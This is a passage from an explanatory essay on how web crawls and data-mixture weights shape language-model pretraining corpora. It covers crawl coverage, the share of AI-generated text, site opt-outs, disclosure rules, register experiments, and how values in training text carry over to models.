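A more modest question is how much of its own territory each crawl covers. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, answer it from the overlaps between crawls. They picture the domains as balls in an urn. In each round the crawler draws a share c of the balls, after which a share α survives to the next round and new balls replace the rest. The share of one crawl's domains that turn up again Δt rounds later should then be

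g(Δt) = c · α^Δt.

If c were 0.8 and α were 0.95, 76% of the domains would reappear one crawl later and about 48% ten crawls later.

The same two numbers also predict how quickly the count of distinct domains grows as crawls accumulate, which provides a test of the model. The model failed this test on 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. The overlaps and the running count gave different values for c and α, because domains don't all have the same chance of surviving or of getting into a crawl. The estimates came much closer once Paris and colleagues divided the urn into a permanent core, which every crawl captures, and a shell of domains that come and go. The core makes up about 40% of the domains, and the estimated coverage per crawl is about 0.78.

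That figure is a share of only the domains that Common Crawl's own rules make eligible, and a domain counts as covered once the crawler has fetched a single page from it. Coverage of individual pages can be much lower. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris and Paris, 2026) applied the simpler version of the method to a separate crawl of German academic sites and found that the crawl captured about 46% of the addresses within its reach.

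Developers usually combine many crawls, so they remove duplicates to keep a page that appears in thirty crawls from counting thirty times. But removing duplicates can't add domains that the crawler never found.

### What the crawler can't reach

A crawler collects only what a site shows anonymous visitors. That excludes private messages, most activity inside apps, and anything behind a login. Facebook and other large social networks have blocked Common Crawl for years, so Common Crawl also misses many public posts. It rarely collects PDFs or other files that aren't web pages. It doesn't record speech, so it can't sample conversation, which Biber estimated to be 90% of ordinary language use.

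Developers fill some of the gaps with separate collections, such as full copies of Wikipedia, scientific papers and out-of-copyright books. Most of this material is also published prose, so the combined corpus still contains very few private letters and very little everyday conversation, both of which the Brown Corpus lacked.

### A quarter of the pages

The crawl also contains a growing amount of text generated by AI or written by people with a language model's help. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 and counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

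Visokay and colleagues used a stratified design for the same reason that applied to science fiction in the Brown Corpus. The most heavily linked 0.001% of domains include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, but a simple random sample of 20,000 domains would contain only 0.2 domains from this group on average. The researchers therefore sorted the domains of each crawl into six tiers by PageRank, a score that counts links and gives more weight to those from well-linked sites. They took every domain in the top tier, drew domains at random from the other five, and then drew pages at random within each chosen domain.

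The team used the old crawls to measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI text. Almost nothing on the web before 2022 came from a capable language model, so they counted every flagged page from those years as a false alarm. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To measure how much AI text the detectors missed, the team ran them on collections of known origin. The main detector caught 72% of the AI text in one English collection, but only 36% in texts in other languages.

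A simplified version of the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the detector flagged 26% of English pages, the true share would be (0.26 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 32%. Visokay and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model that lets the error rates differ by language and type of site, and includes the uncertainty about those rates in its estimate.

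An estimated 23.6% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for pages in English only and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for commercial sites (.com) and about 6% for the sites of American universities and government bodies (.edu and .gov).

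The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. The estimate assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Most variations on the model gave between 22% and 24%, but in a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate drift freely, the result ranged from 9% to 22%. The share also depends on which pages are counted. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the marketing firm Graphite that found nearly half of English-language articles to be mainly AI-generated, and a Pew Research Center figure of 10% for English pages of every kind, with no correction for detector error.

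### Counting pages or counting links

The overall figure is a weighted average. If tier j has weight wⱼ and a share pⱼ of its pages contain AI text, then

overall share = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ, where the weights add up to 1.

Visokay and colleagues give two sets of weights. One counts every page equally. The other uses each tier's share of total PageRank, which is roughly the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on that tier's pages.

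| Tier | Share of domains | Weight by pages | Weight by links | Pages with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Upper-middle | 0.009% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Middle | 0.09% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 13.2–27.5% |
| Lower-middle | 0.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 13.2–27.5% |
| Bottom | 9% | 28.3% | 15.4% | 13.2–27.5% |
| Tail | 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

The share of AI text rises steadily from the top tier to the tail, so the three tiers with a range must lie somewhere between their neighbours. That is enough to set limits on the answer by links. The three tiers with exact figures contribute 0.302 × 11.6 + 0.101 × 13.2 + 0.213 × 27.5, or 10.7 percentage points. The others hold 38.4% of the link weight and add between 5.1 and 10.6 points. Weighted by links, then, between about 16% and 21% of the web contains AI text, compared with 23.6% when every page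 counts the same. (The weights are averages over all 71 crawls, so these limits are approximate.)

Counting pages measures what has been published, while counting links roughly approximates what people read. Pretraining does neither, because a model learns from tokens, so longer pages count for more. About 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained AI text, compared with 15% of the shortest pages. Weighting by tokens would therefore raise the figure above 23.6%, towards 30%, unless AI text tends to appear on the shorter pages within each length group.

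Common Crawl's ranking probably lowers the figure for AI text, because the least-linked domains have the most AI text and the crawler is most likely to skip them.

### Whether machine-written text belongs

Anyone who hopes to learn a society's values from how its members write, as Grieve and colleagues do, has a good reason to leave out text written by chatbots. If a chatbot writes a roofing contractor's website, the site's tone and caution come more from the chatbot's developer than from roofers. A model trained on that site learns one company's earlier decisions about how a chatbot should behave as though they were common usage. Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme, future models would write less like people and more like previous versions of themselves.

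But the contractor chose to publish the page, and may have corrected it first. Politicians put their names to speeches that others wrote, and corpus linguists would not exclude those speeches. The 23.6% also includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. Customers read the page whoever wrote it, so a corpus of the language people encounter in 2026 would be incomplete without it.

I think whether a corpus should include machine-written text depends on which of the three goals it serves. A corpus of opinions should leave out views that no person holds. A corpus of the language in use should include machine-written text and label it where possible. In a corpus for teaching good conduct, a text's content matters more than who or what wrote it, since plenty of human writing sets a bad example.

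It is difficult to remove AI text without also discarding human text. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, about 202 of every 1,000 pages that mix English with another language contain AI text. At the error rates above, the main detector would remove about 145 of those pages and 227 of the other 798, so most of the discarded pages would be human-written. A developer could avoid the problem by using only crawls from before 2022, but the training data would then contain nothing about the years since.

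### Owners who withdraw their text

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers should stay out of which parts of a site. These requests have no legal force of their own, but Common Crawl obeys them.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) traced these files back to 2016 for the sites behind three widely used training corpora, all built from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the figure was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it had risen from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it was nearly 45%.

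Website owners blocked some crawlers more than others. Among the largest sources in one corpus, sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 4.1% for Meta's. Many more sites restricted use in some way through their terms of service, affecting 45–55% of all tokens, but most crawlers don't check those terms.

Survey researchers would recognise this as non-response. It does the most damage when the people who refuse differ from those who answer, and here they do. Suppose news makes up 10% of a corpus, and 45% of it withdraws along with 5% of everything else. News then falls to 6% of what remains. Longpre and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards company websites and online shops. (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) takes up what such restrictions do to models' politics.)

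Withdrawal also affects only later crawls. One of the three corpora comes entirely from a crawl of April 2019, so a newspaper that blocked the crawler in 2023 is still in it. A developer who relies on the archive has such publishers' old articles but not their new ones.

There is less evidence about what has happened since the 2024 audit. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens would become off limits by April 2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A crawler can ignore a robots.txt file, but it can't ignore this block. According to *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, from the marketing newsletter metehanai, the top 1,000 websites now block Common Crawl's crawler more than any other, including OpenAI's. If so, the order has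 reversed since the audit, when OpenAI's crawler was blocked more than Common Crawl's.

The size of the crawl doesn't show whether its makeup has changed, because Common Crawl can fill its quota from other sites when one withdraws. It still collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026, and a crawl can stay the same size for years while losing newspapers and gaining marketing copy. Some site owners are trying to get in. A post on Common Crawl's site describes search marketers who have started to watch the centrality ranking, hoping that chatbots will learn about their clients.

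### What developers disclose

Outsiders can work out what Common Crawl samples because it publishes its archive, index and link data. They can seldom work out what a finished model's training data samples. Baack found that leading companies, citing competition, had increasingly stopped describing their pretraining data, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. Even developers who name Common Crawl don't always say which crawls they used or how they filtered them. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers released the data itself.

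The European Union now requires some disclosure. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The template requires a provider to:

- give the amount of training text within one of three broad bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens
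- name the large public datasets it used, and say whether it also used licensed data, its own users' data or text generated by AI
- for pages it crawled itself, name the crawlers, give the dates, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of text (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer)
- describe how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

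A reader would learn a fair amount from this about the sampling frame but much less about the sample, because a provider doesn't have to say how much text came from each domain, or what share of the total was news, fiction or forum posts. A provider that downloads Common Crawl instead of running its own crawl can name it as a public dataset and need not list the domains. By contrast, Francis and Kucera's manual for the Brown Corpus identified the source of all 500 extracts.

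## How much of each kind of text

The compilers of the Brown Corpus fixed the number of extracts in each category before they drew any texts. Developers of language models make the same decision by setting mixture weights, the shares of training that go to each kind of text. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, give the formal version. The developer divides the collected text into n kinds and gives kind i a weight kᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. The model then learns from the blend

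P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ,

where Pᵢ is the distribution of text within kind i. The loss that training pushes down is a blend with the same weights. A kind of text with a weight of 0.1% therefore accounts for a thousandth of the loss, however much it matters to the people who will use the model.

Mixture weights set how much of each kind of text a model trains on, much as quotas set how many people from each group are in a stratified sample. A pollster who interviews 500 people in England and 500 in Wales can still estimate what the two nations think together, by multiplying each nation's result by its share of the population. Pretraining has no such correction, so if half the training text is Welsh, the model learns as if half of all text were Welsh, and only the wording of a prompt can shift it back towards English.

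Many developers keep each kind of text at the share it has in their collected data. Chen and colleagues list this method, proportional sampling, among the common defaults. It repeats no source more than necessary, but the shares reflect only what the developer collected, so they carry over biases in the crawl. Other simple rules give every kind of text the same weight, or give more weight to sources with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia.

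### Smoothing between languages

Proportional weights work badly for small languages, which would get almost no training. Equal weights would have the model read the same few Welsh pages over and over. The usual compromise raises each language's share pᵢ to a power α between 0 and 1, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α.

Suppose a corpus is 99% English and 1% Welsh, and α is 0.3. Then 0.99^0.3 is about 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 is about 0.251, so Welsh gets 0.251/(0.997 + 0.251), or 20% of the training. With α at 0.7 it gets 3.9%. An α of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and an α of 0 makes them equal.

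Real models have used both values in this example. According to Chen and colleagues, the multilingual model mBERT used 0.7, while XLM-R and mT5 used 0.3. A newer model, mmBERT, started at 0.7 and moved to 0.5 and then 0.3, so the small languages made up a larger share of the text later in training.

Smoothing changes how often a model trains on a text but doesn't create new text. If the corpus above has 100 billion tokens and the model trains on that many, an α of 0.3 means it trains on each Welsh page about 20 times. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found almost no harm from up to four passes over the same text and worse results from many more. An α of 0.7 would keep the Welsh pages just within four passes. A rule called UniMax makes the shares as equal as possible without repeating any language's text more than a set number of times.

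The same formula can balance kinds of text within a language. In *AFROSCOPE*, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) applied it with α at 0.3 to 640 African languages, and then again to the sources within each language. Religious text, mostly translations of the Bible, made up 73.1% of the sentences in one of the collections they drew on and 94.7% in another. In their own dataset, Bible-derived text still made up 53.5%. They built the dataset for software that identifies the language of a text, but anyone building a chatbot for these languages would face the same shortage of other text. If the only digital text in a language is a translation of the Bible, the corpus for that language will consist entirely of that translation, whatever the value of α.

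### Sorting the web by topic and format

Software can usually identify what language a text is in, but it is harder to identify what kind of text it is, such as a sermon or a product review. A web crawl labels neither. Developers used to get rough strata without extra work because they assembled corpora from named parts, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a collection of books. Once nearly all the text came from Common Crawl, they no longer had separate parts to weight.

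In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorial, comment section and academic writing, to divide web text into strata. The formats are close to what linguists call registers. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce its labels, because running the large one over a whole crawl would cost too much. On pages where the large model was confident, the two models' labels matched about 94% of the time for topics and 92% for formats. They then used the small model to label 200 billion tokens of web text.

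Once the text was labeled, they could search for how much weight to give each kind. They trained 512 tiny models of 50 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens in a different random mixture, and tested all of them. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the test result from the weights, and used it to search for the best mixture, allowing no kind of text more than 6.5 times its natural share. The target tests were MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible way to continue a description of an everyday scene.

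| Kind of text | Share of the corpus | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorial (format) | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| Comment section (format) | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
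| Audio transcript (format) | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Targeting MMLU produces a very different corpus from targeting HellaSwag. Pages about family, friends and relationships almost disappear when MMLU is the only target, but become more common than on the web when HellaSwag is. Transcripts of speech become less common in both cases.

Wettig and colleagues then trained models of about 1 billion parameters on text mixed according to the combined topic and format weights tuned for both tests. The average score over nine tests rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. Eight of the nine scores rose, while Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in social situations, fell from 49.9% to 49.3%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but Social IQa was not one of the targets, so the search would not have avoided a larger drop either.

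Filters that score pages one at a time also change the mixture, even though nobody sets a weight for each kind of text. FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that selects pages for their educational value, raised science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% of the text and cut social life from 4.8% to 1.3%. Copying the filter's shares of topics and formats but picking the pages within them at random still gave 84% of its average improvement. Much of what developers call quality is therefore a preference for certain kinds of text.

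### One register at a time

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) took their strata from corpus linguistics. They used the English part of HPLT, a large collection of web text in which a classifier has labelled each document by register. They chose a version that had been deduplicated but not cleaned further, because cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, using up to 100 billion tokens per model, and ran nine standard multiple-choice tests.

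| Register | Tokens available (billions) | Share of the nine registers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description (wikis, information sites) | 695 | 24.4% | 43.7% |
| Narrative (news, blogs) | 545 | 19.1% | 44.1% |
| Informational persuasion (advertisements) | 421 | 14.8% | 39.3% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 416 | 14.6% | 44.7% |
| Interactive discussion (forums) | 314 | 11.0% | 43.1% |
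| Machine translation | 306 | 10.7% | 37.4% |
| How-to and instructions | 100 | 3.5% | 44.7% |
| Spoken (interviews, speeches) | 32 | 1.1% | 42.2% |
| Lyrical (songs, poems) | 20 | 0.7% | 35.8% |

A model trained on a random sample of the whole collection scored 45.7%, better than any of the nine. This only partly supports Biber's view that a corpus needs the full range of a language, because several selective mixtures did better. A model trained only on pages that the classifier labelled as both instructions and information scored 46.5%. One trained on an equal mixture of those pages, instructions, descriptions and opinion scored 47.5%, the best result in the study.

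Opinion text did surprisingly well. Adding it to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%, and the model trained on opinion alone did well on commonsense questions and on Social IQa. News alone scored only 41.8%, below the broader narrative register it belongs to, which is surprising because most developers think of newspapers as good text.

The result closest to conduct is on Social IQa, where the model trained on narrative text improved by about 3 percentage points during training. The model trained on pages that mix instructions with information improved by about as much, and no other model improved more. It makes sense that stories about people would help a model predict what people do and feel. But 3 points is not much, and predicting how people will react is different from treating them well, since con artists also need to predict reactions.

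Conversational text did poorly in the tests. Adding forum discussions to a mixture of five kinds of text lowered the average score from 47.2% to 46.4%, and adding speech as well left it at 46.5%. Every mixture had equal amounts of each kind, so each addition also reduced the share of everything else. Myntti and colleagues point out that the discussions may have done harm or may only have displaced more useful text. They trained a single model for each mixture, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. They also note that their tests put some registers at a disadvantage. For example, none measures poetic ability, which one would expect a model trained on lyrics to have. The tests also don't measure tact, which people practise mostly in conversation.

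### How far the web is from everyday talk

The token counts also show roughly what the web contains. Spoken text makes up 32 billion of the 2,849 billion tokens in the nine registers, or about 1%, and interactive discussion makes up about 11%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because a document with several labels counts several times in the total. Documents with no label are not counted. Wettig and colleagues labeled a different crawl and found a similar mix, with 2.5% audio transcripts and about 9% comment sections and question-and-answer forums.

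Biber estimated that conversation makes up about 90% of ordinary language use. Spoken language makes up only 1% of text on the web, and most of that differs from conversation because speakers in interviews and speeches know they have an audience. Forum threads are closer to conversation because people answer each other, but they do so in writing and often as strangers.

Reweighting can't close this gap. Training on all 32 billion spoken tokens four times would give 128 billion tokens, about 2% of a run the length of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens). A corpus that was 90% speech could have at most about 142 billion tokens, including those repeats.

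### Standard errors and rare habits

Biber wouldn't have wanted such a corpus, and part of the reason is statistical. Suppose the rate of some feature, such as the passive voice, varies between texts with a standard deviation of s. The average rate in a sample of n texts then has a standard error, or typical distance from the true average, of

SE = s / √n.

Halving the standard error of a feature's average frequency takes four times as many texts. Rare features usually need more texts than common ones because their frequencies tend to vary more relative to their average. If nouns average 200 per thousand words with a standard deviation of 40, getting the standard error down to 5% of the average takes (40/10)² = 16 texts. If conditional clauses average 2 per thousand words with a standard deviation of 2, the same relative precision takes (2/0.1)² = 400 texts.

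By the same formula, proportional samples also give imprecise estimates for rare kinds of text. A sample of 500 texts in Biber's proportions would have 450 conversations and about 5 pieces of academic prose, so the standard error would be s/21 for conversation and s/2.2 for academic prose. Dividing the sample equally among nine kinds of text would give each about 55 texts and an error of about s/7.5. Estimates for conversation would be roughly three times less precise, but those for academic prose would be more than three times more precise, which is worthwhile for anyone who wants to compare the two.

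A corpus of trillions of tokens contains more than enough of any common kind of text, so the formula matters mainly for very rare kinds. Some of the conduct that people want from an assistant is rare in public writing. Suppose one document in ten million shows a professional admitting a serious mistake to the person it harmed. A corpus of five billion documents would contain 500 of them. At that natural proportion, they would account for about a ten-millionth of the loss, so a model could predict all of them badly and its total loss would barely rise. A developer who wants the model to learn from them has to give them extra weight, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about well-behaved AI. Repeating the same documents stops helping after a few passes, so the developer may also need to find or write more.

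Oversampling a habit also requires knowing which texts contain it, and these may not be the obvious ones. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained existing models on a further 30 million tokens of Québec French, varying the balance between formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) and informal text (forums, social media and transcribed speech). They then tested the models on the meanings of regional expressions. In the model that gained most from the extra training, formal text alone raised the score from 27.5 to 35.7, while informal text alone raised it only to 28.2. Informal text alone lowered the score in eight of the nine models tested, even though one might expect people to use such expressions mostly on forums and in speech.

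Most of the gain came from literature. Replacing the literary texts with more of everything else cut the score from 33.7 to 28.3, while replacing Wikipedia, which had supplied twice as much text, made no difference. Doubling an even mixture of formal and informal text to 60 million tokens added only 0.1. With the formal text, the same model's score for reading comprehension in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7, a drop that an average over all the tests would have hidden. The experiment was small and concerned vocabulary rather than conduct, but it suggests that the text with the most apologies may not be the best for teaching a model to apologise.

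### What developers tune the weights for

Developers increasingly use automated searches, like the one in *Organize the Web*, to choose how much of each kind of text to include. In *Olmix*, which describes the method behind Olmo 3, Chen and colleagues used about three models of 30 million parameters for each kind of text. They judged the mixtures on 52 tests of mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. With 64 kinds of text, the best mixture matched the final score of proportional sampling in a third of the training steps.

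Other developers aim at similar targets. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports especially large gains in coding and mathematical reasoning from its own search. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) criticises automated searches because they have been shown to work only on simple general abilities, but the harder abilities it discusses are also mathematics and code. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat the goal as lower loss or better test results, and mention only in passing that a mixture dominated by narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training.

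No published study, from 2026 or earlier, appears to have set the weights of ordinary text for their effect on a model's values. Several come close:

- *MixtureVitae* (2025) compares four models that differ only in their pretraining dataset. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test ranged from 71% to 92%. The ranking depended on the test, and the model trained on the MixtureVitae dataset was the safest of the four on one and the least safe on another. The researchers measured safety after training and didn't use it to choose the weights, and the datasets differ in much more than their proportions.
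- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) finds that scores on two tests of values depended mainly on pretraining. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% made little difference to them, though it did make the models harder to trick into misbehaving. The method adds specially written text and leaves the balance of registers alone.
- *AutoMixAlign* (2025) does tune weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, but between sets of preference data in post-training.

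Filling the gap wouldn't take much computing. The 512 small models in *Organize the Web* took about 360 hours on a single high-end chip. A researcher could repeat the search with a different target, such as how much more probability a model assigns to a considerate reply than to a callous one.

The answer may not carry over to a full-sized assistant. Chen and colleagues found that mixtures rank in nearly the same order on models with as few as 15 million parameters as on models with 1 billion, but they checked this for mathematics, code and commonsense questions. A model with 15 million parameters can barely hold a conversation, so its preferences between replies may reflect little more than which words are common.

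The researcher would also have to choose a test of values, and that choice could change the mixture a great deal. Switching from one respectable test to another raised the share of pages about family and friends in the topic mixture from 0.1% to 6.1%. The best mixture for a test of refusing dangerous requests might differ just as much from the best mixture for a test of comforting the bereaved.

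## Whether the values in a text become the model's values

A model trained on thousands of sermons against gambling will learn to write such sermons. If a user asks it whether to play online poker, it may still reply that this is a matter of personal choice. A more representative corpus helps with alignment only if the opinions and morals in the text carry over to what the model says when it hasn't been asked to imitate that text.

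To show that a corpus caused a model's views, a researcher has to change the training text and keep everything else the same. That is expensive, so most studies compare finished models, which differ in size, design and post-training as well as in training text.

### Putting survey questions to a model

To measure a model's values, researchers usually borrow questions from surveys of people. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart together cover 92 countries and ask about religion, family, work and politics. The simplest method is to give a model the same questions and record its answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, argue against this because models agree too readily with whatever the question proposes and because people seldom ask chatbots survey questions. They instead asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write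 their replies. Another model then marked each reply as for or against, and the share in favour became the model's score for that topic.

They compared these scores with a country's using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the topics in the same order of popularity. It ignores how popular each topic is. If three policies have 20%, 50% and 80% support in a country and a model gives them 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1, even though the model's figure for the least popular policy is three times the country's.

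A distance between distributions doesn't have this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the answers in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two bell-shaped distributions of scores on a single value, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

W = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²].

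Suppose a country's respondents average 0.5 on a scale of attachment to tradition, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a model's answers average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then W² is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and W is about 0.36. The difference in means accounts for 69% of W². If the model's mean matched the country's, W would still be 0.2, because the model's answers vary less than the respondents' do.

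Zhang and colleagues converted the answers of about 95,000 people and 106 models into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction, and measured the distance across all ten. The two countries furthest apart were separated by 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. Differences in means accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. Answers from the same model also varied less than answers from different people. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less spread in their answers than any country, so these models were far from the distributional pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues described.

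### Unsteady answers

These tests are less reliable than their precise scores suggest. Rystrøm and colleagues asked each model about the same topics in different wordings and correlated the answers. Repeated samples of human respondents correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' answers were less consistent, especially outside English. A model whose opinions change with the wording can't closely match any country's opinions, so a model that only becomes more consistent will appear better aligned. Consistency predicted how well a model matched human opinion better than the model's skill in the language did.

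A model's answers also depend on the social situation described in the question. When Zhang and colleagues added such descriptions, pressure from social norms significantly changed the answers on eight of the ten values, and pressure from hierarchy changed them on six. Some of this may be reasonable, since people also answer differently in front of their boss, but it means a model has no single score to attribute to its corpus.

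Base models are also hard to test for values because they are bad at answering questions of any kind. The base version of talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, recalled 2.9% of the historical events from before that year in one test. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers), it recalled 34.5%. Much of the knowledge was presumably in the base model already. A base model's low score on a test of values may likewise mean only that it hasn't learned to answer questions.

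Even a perfect survey would measure only stated opinions, which can differ from behavior. Many people tell pollsters that honesty is important and then pad their expenses, and a model can also endorse a principle in one conversation and break it in the next.

### Partisan text

The best-known experiment on political text is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are tiny by current standards. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used two models from 2019, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They further pretrained copies of each model, each copy on one of six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, so that they could test the effect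 of ordinary partisan writing.

They then ran the political compass test, an online quiz with 62 statements that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. For RoBERTa, they put each statement in front of "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability that the blank would be filled by words like "agree" and "endorse" with the probability of words like "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote free replies, which another model classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

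The models generally shifted toward the political leaning, left or right, of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On the social scale, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on average and news by 0.64. On the economic scale, news had the larger average effect, at 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Training for longer on more partisan text did not drive the scores to the extremes.

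This evidence is causal because all the versions of a model started out the same and differed only in the added text. The added text also affected more than quiz answers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech. The left-wing Reddit version scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people, and the right-wing one scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-wing version scored 86.9 and the left-wing one 85.1. These differences are small, but they remained after both versions were fine-tuned on the same labelled data.

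Feng and colleagues admit that the quiz is a weak measure. It concentrates on Western debates, and critics say that its statements are vague, its scoring is unclear and it has a libertarian tilt. They also found that a family of older models was more socially conservative than the newer GPT family, and suggested that the older models had learned more from books and the GPT models more from the web. This is only a correlation, since the two families differ in many other ways.

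Whether real corpora are becoming more partisan is a separate question. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had assessed. They found that 58% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 20% of left-leaning outlets and 4% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55% blocked it, compared with 4% of those rated low.

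They also classified about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. In FineWeb, a popular training set built from Common Crawl, the sites with the most one-sided audiences supplied 27.7% of the tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. The size of the change is uncertain, because the paper's discussion section gives much larger increases between the years before 2023 and the years since, 54.6% for sites on the left and 43.5% for sites on the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also acknowledge that the blocking may not have caused the change.

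They trained no models, so any effect on a model's politics has to be inferred. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on a model's average position would be slight. Most of their wholly partisan corpora moved a model only a little, and here the partisan share rose by about three percentage points, with growth on both sides. Polarisation seems a more plausible consequence. When Feng and colleagues split their corpora at Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most models ended up further from the centre after training on the later text than after training on the earlier text.

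### Danish questions and American answers

Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that if a model's values come from pretraining, its answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion, and that if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, its answers should resemble American opinion. They prompted models in Danish and Dutch, because most speakers of each live in one country, and in English and Portuguese, which many countries share. They never mentioned a nationality in the prompts.

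The results fit neither account well. Of six models from Google and OpenAI, five were closer to American opinion than to local opinion when tested in Dutch, three when tested in Danish and none when tested in Portuguese. The amount of text in each language doesn't explain this, because the web has more Dutch than Danish. Most countries in the study also had fairly similar opinions, with correlations usually between 0.7 and 0.95, so it is hard to tell a Danish answer from an American one. No model's correlation with human opinion was much above 0.4.

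Skill in a language did not reliably predict how well a model matched local opinion either. In all four languages, Google's Gemma models matched it better as their language skills improved. OpenAI's models did so only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled ones matched it worse. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups, and found that models fluent in a language often knew little about the culture. Knowing a country's customs is different from sharing its values, but a model can hardly apply customs it doesn't know.

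All of this evidence is correlational. Rystrøm and colleagues compared commercial models whose makers had changed the size, the data and the post-training together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts an earlier observation, also correlational, that GPT-3 had an "American accent" in its values. When GPT-3 summarised part of an Australian firearms law, it shifted the moral emphasis towards American attitudes. American text in the training data is the obvious explanation, but nobody retrained GPT-3 without it. A direct test of the Danish case would be to train two models that differ only in how much Danish text they get, and then compare how closely each matches Danish opinion.

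### Models of the past

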